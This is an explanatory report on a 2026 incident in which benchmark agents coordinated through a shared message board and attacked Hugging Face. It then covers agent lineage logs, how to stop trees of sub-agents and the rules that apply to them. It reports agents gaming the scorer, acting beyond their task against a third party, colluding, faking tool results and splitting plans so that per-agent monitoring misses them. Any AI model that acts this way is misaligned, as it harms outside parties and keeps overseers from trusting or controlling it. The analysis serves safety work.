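On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work on its own task without contact with the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

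Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

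The agents were launched by OpenAI's evaluation runs, not by one another, so limits on spawning would not have prevented the incident. The incident is still relevant to generated teams because the agents formed an organisation that nobody had designed. One agent started the message board and shared its research with a second agent that had the same task. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods, and other agents often passed parts of them on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

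Most of the agents' effort went into cheating on the benchmark. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents that discovered the board usually had one of these tasks and tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

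The behaviour spread quickly among agents that saw the messages. More than 50 joined the board within a few hours of the first message. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total.

Limits on individual agents did little to restrain the group. Each agent had its own budget and its run eventually ended, but other agents could still use its messages. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left to carry out experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. On July 12, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Time limits therefore helped end the attack, but only after it had partly succeeded.

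The incident also shows how little one agent's refusal can achieve. A reader on the forum LessWrong quotes a passage from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* about an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Hundreds of other agents continued. A refusal can protect people from a group of agents only if it triggers an alarm or stops other agents.

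One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted each other's assignments. If so, training a model to work well in a team could also lead it to join teams it shouldn't. The investigators did not test this.

They also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the report can't show which countermeasure would have worked. Its findings do suggest that developers should check that isolated agents can't reach each other, and watch every shared service for unexpected messages. Monitoring each agent separately can miss a plan when hundreds of agents each carry out a small part of it. Agents also need a way to report that a task is impossible without being marked as having failed, for much the same reason that they need a way to refuse.

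### Who did what, and on whose behalf?

After an incident, investigators have to find out which agent acted, who created it and who was responsible for it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose IDs for individual agents and ways of tying an agent's actions to a person or company. In a team that creates its own members, an ID is much more useful if it comes with a lineage log, a record of how the agent came to exist. For each agent, this log could contain:

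- its own ID and its parent's ID
- the person or organisation at the top of the chain
- its model, brief and permissions
- when it started, when its authority expires and when it stopped

With such a log, an investigator can trace a suspicious payment through the parent IDs back to the original request. They can also list every agent a faulty orchestrator created, directly or indirectly. OpenClaw already stores the lineage and roles of nested sub-agents, but only within its own system. If an agent hires another company's agent, both companies have to record the connection in a compatible format.

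The July incident shows how hard it is to investigate agents without good records. The agents chose their own names on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages back to the agents that sent them. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times.

At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out fakes that were harder to spot. Logs should therefore come from a system that agents can't change, rather than from the agents' own reports.

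Complete logs can still be too long for people to read. Many of the 1,300 transcripts contained millions of tokens, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This analysis was also hard to check. It often involved large trees of sub-agents and produced well over a thousand pages. The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

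For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work of the agents directly below it and sign a report on it. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A checks B's work and B's signed report on C, so A has less to read. But a signature only proves who wrote a report, so the report could still be wrong, and B may share C's misunderstanding if both use the same model.

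They also want responsibility to stay clear as chains grow. At certain points, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Accepting liability makes sense only if a company or insurer backs the agent, because an agent can't pay compensation. When the sub-agents are all inside a single company's product, that company would be the obvious party to hold responsible.

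The second option brings a person back in, but a person can approve something without controlling it. Reviewing all 590 of MegaAgent's agents for two minutes each would take almost 20 hours, while the agents finished in 50 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues warn against making people responsible for results they can't really influence, so that they end up taking the blame for a machine's mistakes. A person would be more useful reviewing ten important decisions carefully than approving hundreds of routine ones.

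### How do you stop a whole tree of agents?

Stopping the main agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents below it. In OpenClaw, sub-agents in a Swarm keep running if their parent finishes normally or reaches its time limit. This is useful if the parent will collect their results later, but it can leave agents running after the user thinks the task is over.

OpenClaw's Stop command cancels the parent's sub-agents and everything below them, and keeps any that are still queued from starting. But the command can time out before it reaches every agent. OpenClaw warns users that some children may still be running after the parent stops, and tells them to list the remaining ones and try again.

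When a developer cancels an agent, Cloudflare, which runs servers for other companies' software, also stops the agents below it. However, according to Cloudflare's *Sub agents*, a cancelled agent restarts with its stored data intact the next time another part of the program calls it. This helps with recovery from a crash, but in an emergency the developer also has to prevent that call.

A safe procedure for stopping a tree would probably have five steps:

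1. Block the creation of new agents throughout the tree. Otherwise an agent could create another while the stop command is on its way.
2. Revoke the tree's permissions, so that an agent that misses the command can't use them.
3. Stop all running agents and clear the queue.
4. Compare the lineage log with the agents that are still running.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until none are left.

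The second step is a useful safeguard because it doesn't require the agent to respond. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic version, in which suspicious behaviour by an agent immediately cancels active permissions throughout the chain. As a further backup, permissions can expire. If they last five minutes and only a working parent can renew them, an abandoned agent can use them for at most five more minutes. But a time limit that is too short would interrupt long jobs whenever the parent is slow to renew them.

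Stopping agents doesn't undo the emails they have sent or the payments they have completed, and it doesn't remove notes that another agent could find later. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend asking a person to confirm serious or irreversible actions before they happen. Stopping a single tree of agents would also not have been enough in the July incident, because the agents came from separate runs. OpenAI would have had to stop all the runs involved and remove the shared messages.

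### Which rules apply to sub-agents today?

The legal duties already in force are mostly general. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to a company whose sub-agents process personal data just as it would if one program did all the work. The EU's AI Act bans practices such as some kinds of social scoring, even when a company divides the work among several agents. Neither law limits spawning or specifically requires a record of which agent created which.

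Singapore's official guidance deals with agents more directly. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, to choose points at which a person must approve an action, and to test and monitor agents. It also expects organisations to give users the information they need to use agents responsibly. These recommendations make sense for sub-agents too, but the framework is voluntary and creates no new offence for companies that ignore it.

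*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes tokens whose permissions narrow at each hand-off, liability firebreaks, and automatic revocation throughout a chain. These are still designs, although parts of them build on established security methods. Spawn limits and stop commands exist in products, where users can test them. A developer could start a tree of several hundred harmless agents, stop the main one at a random moment, and count how many are still running a minute later. The test could also include an agent that keeps trying to create others, one that has lost contact with its parent, and one that has already been replaced.
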